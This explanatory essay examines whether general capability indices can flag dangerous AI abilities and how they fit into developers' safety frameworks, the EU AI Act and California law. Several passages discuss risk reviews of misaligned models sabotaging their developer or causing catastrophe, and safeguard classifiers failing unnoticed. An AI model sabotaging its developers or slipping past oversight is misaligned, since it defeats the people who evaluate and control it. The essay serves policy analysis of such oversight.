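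A model can also cause harm without being near the frontier or unusual for its general level of capability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model on the Cyber ECI, about equal to the leading closed models of half a year earlier. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. A developer that exempted models from testing because they were well behind the leaders could miss dangerous ones, since the danger depends on how well defended the targets are rather than on how a model compares with other models.

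### Dangers that nobody has a test for

The strongest argument for using a general score is that it may be the only evidence about dangerous abilities that no one has thought to test. A developer with a good hacking test has little need to predict hacking ability from an average.

To extend the earlier example, suppose there are ten dangerous abilities without tests, each with a correlation of 0.7 with general ability and otherwise unrelated to one another. A model with an average general score has about a 2% chance of being past the danger level on any one of them, and a 16% chance of being past it on at least one. For a model one standard deviation above average, these chances rise to 13% and 76%. The general score is therefore quite a good guide to whether a model has some dangerous ability that developers should look for, even though it remains a poor guide to each one.

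The number ten and the correlation are both invented. The calculation depends on dangerous abilities rising together with ordinary ones, and AISI has some evidence that they do. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that hacking ability increasingly emerges from general improvements in autonomy and programming, without developers explicitly training for it. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones, soon after Mythos Preview, which a different company built. If the leading developers' models keep gaining the same dangerous ability at about the same time, the cause is more likely to be something the models share than a peculiarity of one company's training data.

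Past correlations between general scores and a dangerous ability may not hold for the next jump in capability. AISI found that open-weight models had narrowed the gap with frontier models in hacking, but cautioned that this does not predict whether they will repeat the more recent gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An unknown ability would be even harder to forecast, because nobody has measured how closely it has followed general scores.

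The choice of general measure also matters, because the measures disagreed so much about GPT-6 Astra. A developer could watch several of them and investigate whenever any jumped, though this would cause more false alarms. But a jump wouldn't show which dangerous abilities to test for, and a high score on ARC-AGI-3's games gives no particular reason to test a model on computer networks. A developer that responded by checking only its model's knowledge of biology would have missed the ability that AISI found.

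## General scores in safety frameworks and law

OpenAI relied on specific tests, not an average, when it announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra. Other large developers make such decisions in much the same way. Each has a safety framework, a policy that names the dangers the company tracks, sets a level of ability for each one, and describes the protections a model at that level needs. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy research group GovAI, notes that these frameworks have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Some of these policies and laws already use general measures, usually alongside other evidence.

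### Thresholds for particular dangers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers four dangers and has no separate threshold for hacking. Two of the dangers involve chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. The other two dangers are the automation of research and sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily.

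OpenAI and Google DeepMind do set levels for hacking. This table compares Anthropic's policy with their 2025 frameworks, in simplified wording:

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help for people with a basic technical background | "High": meaningful help for novices in making known threats | Help that adds harm on a severe scale |
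| Hacking | No separate threshold | "High": automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Help with high-impact attacks that adds harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Replacing all research staff, or doubling the rate of AI progress | "Critical": a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Automating a research team's work, or substantially speeding up AI progress |

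Few of these levels include a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies on 65 criteria, and eight got 10% or less for quantitative thresholds. Google DeepMind, for example, referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. In its current policy, which is newer than the assessment, Anthropic still writes that it can't give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision after comparing the risks with the benefits.

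Some proposals set a threshold for harm instead. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would block a model if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This is closer to what the public cares about than any test score, but someone has to estimate whether a particular model would cause that much harm. Raman, Madkour and colleagues warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that estimates for rare catastrophes tend to give a very broad range instead of a clear cutoff. A general score is much more precise, but it is less directly related to harm.

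### When general progress is itself the danger

The thresholds for AI research differ because they depend directly on how fast general capability improves. A model that greatly speeds up AI research could bring all the other dangers sooner, whichever subject it is best at.

A model meets Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects "aggregate capabilities" to improve at double the rate they would without significant help from AI. The new rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automated research must be a plausible cause of much of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

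Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. Together, these changes are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the rate, one year would bring two ninefold increases, or an 81-fold increase.

A capability index suits this threshold because it puts several generations of models on one scale. In April 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which used internal as well as public benchmarks. Anthropic fitted two connected lines to its models' scores and compared the slopes. With the lines meeting at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate of progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the lines meeting at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a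 year, a factor of 4.28. Whether the rate had doubled therefore depended on where the lines met.

The higher estimate also depends heavily on release dates. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 61 days after Opus 4.6. At 67.4 points a year, that is a gain of about 11 points. If the company had waited another two months, the same gain would have been about 34 points a year, barely more than double the earlier rate. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend.

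A slope also can't show what caused the speed-up. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved and concluded that people, not AI, had made the advances it could identify. In a survey, its employees estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would make overall progress less than twice as fast, because research also needs computing power to test ideas.

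By the summer, the figures were very close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in mid-July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

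Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, in a filing for its stock market listing. According to Zinner, it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy allows for expected as well as observed progress. In the filing, Anthropic also acknowledged that much of the evidence comes from "lagging indicators". An index can score a model only once it exists, after the research behind it is finished.

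Crossing this threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, full records of its AI development, systematic checks of its models' behavior, and reports reviewed by at least one outside expert, but it doesn't stop a release. OpenAI's threshold requires a larger speed-up, to five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. The time requirement makes it less sensitive to one unusually good model.

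### Choosing which models to test

Besides tracking the speed of progress, a general score could be used to select models for fuller testing, to determine when to repeat the tests, to support the claim that a model weaker than a safe one is also safe, or as the sole basis for a release decision.

The law already uses a general measure to select models, though usually computing power rather than a test score. The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This category includes models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in it if training took more than 10^25 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 10^25 operations.

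The presumption requires the model's developer to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't ban the model. The developer can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also place a model below the limit in the category after considering its number of parameters, training data, types of input and output, benchmark results, and number of users. Because benchmark results are among these criteria, a capability index could already count as evidence under the Act.

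A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set a higher threshold, requiring developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 uses the same figure to define a frontier model. A compute threshold becomes less protective each year as improved training methods yield more capability from the same number of operations.

A capability score would include those improvements and the effects of later training. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, and its Joint Research Centre has studied ways to classify models by their abilities instead. But a developer can estimate compute before training starts and has to wait until training ends to measure the finished model's capability. If the category is defined by comparison with the most advanced models, a model could also drop out of it because rivals had improved,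 without becoming any less dangerous.

The main objection to using a general score to select models for fuller tests is that it can miss a dangerous one. GPT-6 Astra scored the same on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index as its much less dangerous predecessor, and a model that writes DNA may have no general score at all. The 2023 order partly addressed specialized models by setting a limit of only 10^23 operations for those trained mainly on biological sequences. A law could require fuller tests of any model that exceeded either a compute limit or a set capability score, with lower limits for risky specialties.

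### Deciding when to test again

Anthropic used to time its tests by "effective compute", which counts better training methods as extra computing power. Its first policy, from 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months.

When tests are scheduled by capability, they become more frequent as progress speeds up. At Anthropic's example rate of ninefold growth a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. At double that rate, it takes less than four months. With a fixed six-month schedule, effective compute would grow threefold between tests at the example rate and ninefold at double the rate.

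The 2023 policy also required a safety buffer, meaning that tests had to give a warning while a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its policy's changelog that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to provide that buffer, and that it could not confidently predict how much warning they would give. It also finished one round of tests three days late, and then extended the interval between rounds to six months so that staff would not have to rush when eliciting a model's best performance.

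That decision reveals a drawback of frequent testing. A hurried evaluation may miss an ability that a slower one would find, so testing every few weeks might make each set of tests less reliable. Dangerous abilities also may not grow in step with general ones. A small improvement at each step of a long cyberattack can take a model from constant failure to frequent success between scheduled tests.

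The danger can also increase when the model stays the same, for example when someone builds better software around it. A sensible schedule would therefore need a time limit as well as a capability trigger. Anthropic's current policy has looser versions of both. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, though the policy does not define "significantly" with a number.

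### Weaker than a model already judged safe

A developer that has judged one model safe could also use a general score to extend its safety argument to weaker models. Anthropic used this reasoning in a February risk report reviewed by METR (2026), where its argument covered Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an earlier report on sabotage that also applied to future models within a stated scope.

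The reasoning works only if the stronger model is safe because of what it can't do. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe such a case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's October review of Anthropic's August report. They considered whether a misaligned model (one with goals its developer did not intend) could cause a catastrophe. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

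If a model poses little risk because its abilities are limited, the same argument should cover any model that is weaker in every relevant way. It does not show that the next, stronger model is also low-risk. A developer that keeps improving its models will eventually have to rely on safeguards and alignment, the parts of the case that Jurkovic and colleagues found less convincing.

A "less capable" model also has to be less capable in the dangerous areas, not just on average. Anthropic's August report described an unreleased system, Model 2, as better than Claude Mythos 5 in some areas and worse in others, but slightly more capable overall. If Model 2 had come first and Anthropic had judged it safe, Mythos 5's lower overall capability would not have shown that Mythos 5 was also safe, because Mythos 5 might have been stronger in a dangerous area.

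An index can support a claim that a model lacks the ability to sabotage its developer, but it can't show that the model has no tendency to try. A weaker model might be more inclined to misbehave than a stronger one, for example because of a mistake in its training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its argument that capabilities and behavioural tendencies could both change suddenly with scale.

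Testers also learn less from finding that one model is weaker than another if they don't know the stronger model's limits. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged instead that the results fitted a "roughly on-trend" advance, and that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The general trend was useful because the specific tasks had become too easy.

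Developers would also have to not extend the rule to models that are "about as capable". If each model could be two ECI points above the last, ten releases could add 20 points, as much as the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, without any of those models getting a full set of tests.

### One number as the only gate

Using a general score as the only condition for release would have the advantage of simplicity. Companies give themselves discretion with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", but anyone could compare a published score with a published limit. OpenAI's proposal for common limits on pretraining loss has some of the same advantage, although OpenAI would combine loss with other measurements.

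But the danger of a release also depends on who can use the model and what safeguards it has. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released together in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

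Epoch AI gives Fable 5.2 a score of 174. A limit of 170 would have kept both versions off the market and denied Mythos to security teams that could use it to find and fix flaws. A limit of 180 would have let Anthropic offer Mythos to everyone. No limit on the underlying model's score could have produced the actual arrangement, because both versions have the same score.

A simple calculation separates the factors:

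successful misuse = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × chance that the model's help is enough.

Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts to misuse a model, and its help is enough in half of the cases that get past the safeguards. If the safeguards stop 99% of attempts, 5 succeed, but if they stop 90%, 50 succeed, even though the model's capability is the same. Restricting access reduces the number of attempts. Only the share of cases in which the model's help is enough depends directly on capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that no company had set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as stopping 99% of attempts to get around them.

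Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to a blog post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of its classifiers, the programs that look for dangerous requests. Anthropic then gave a less favourable assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons during that period. Its models' benchmark scores would not have revealed the problem. Amodei (2026) likewise argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them.

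A capability score comes closer to being enough to judge the risk of an open-weight model, because the developer can't rely on filters and refusals for long once people have downloaded it. Even then, a general score would have to predict the specific danger well.

### Who takes the measurements

If a rule depends on a score, someone has to calculate that score before the decision is made. Epoch AI is independent of the developers whose models it ranks, but many of the results it uses are published only when a model is released or later. Anthropic can score a model earlier, but its version of the index includes internal benchmarks, so outsiders can't reproduce its scores.

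Even independent evaluators depend on the company for much of their evidence. Before Claude Mythos 5.1's release in September, METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

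The terms of these outside reviews have varied. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the conclusions didn't change. For the November review of automated research, METR received extensive private data and could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important. According to Zinner, Anthropic withheld some material from the public, including forecasts for future models. Outsiders can't fully check Anthropic's November 10 decision because it was based partly on what the company expected from future models.

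METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of the AI agents that developers use internally, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The UK's AI Security Institute runs its own tests of hacking ability, including some that showed how far GPT-6 Astra had advanced.

Anthropic's policy covers outside review in more detail than most. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, must approve them. Anthropic gives them a nearly complete version of the risk report and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But the full process is mandatory only when the Trust requests it, or when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out important information. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures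 but doesn't assess whether its decisions were right.

Unlike these voluntary arrangements, SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A numerical limit would be easier to enforce than a phrase such as "meaningful help", but only if the regulator could measure the score or trust whoever did. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether each case is good enough. A general score could help them decide which developers must make a case, but to judge the case they would also need to see the specific tests, the safeguards and the plans for who will have access.
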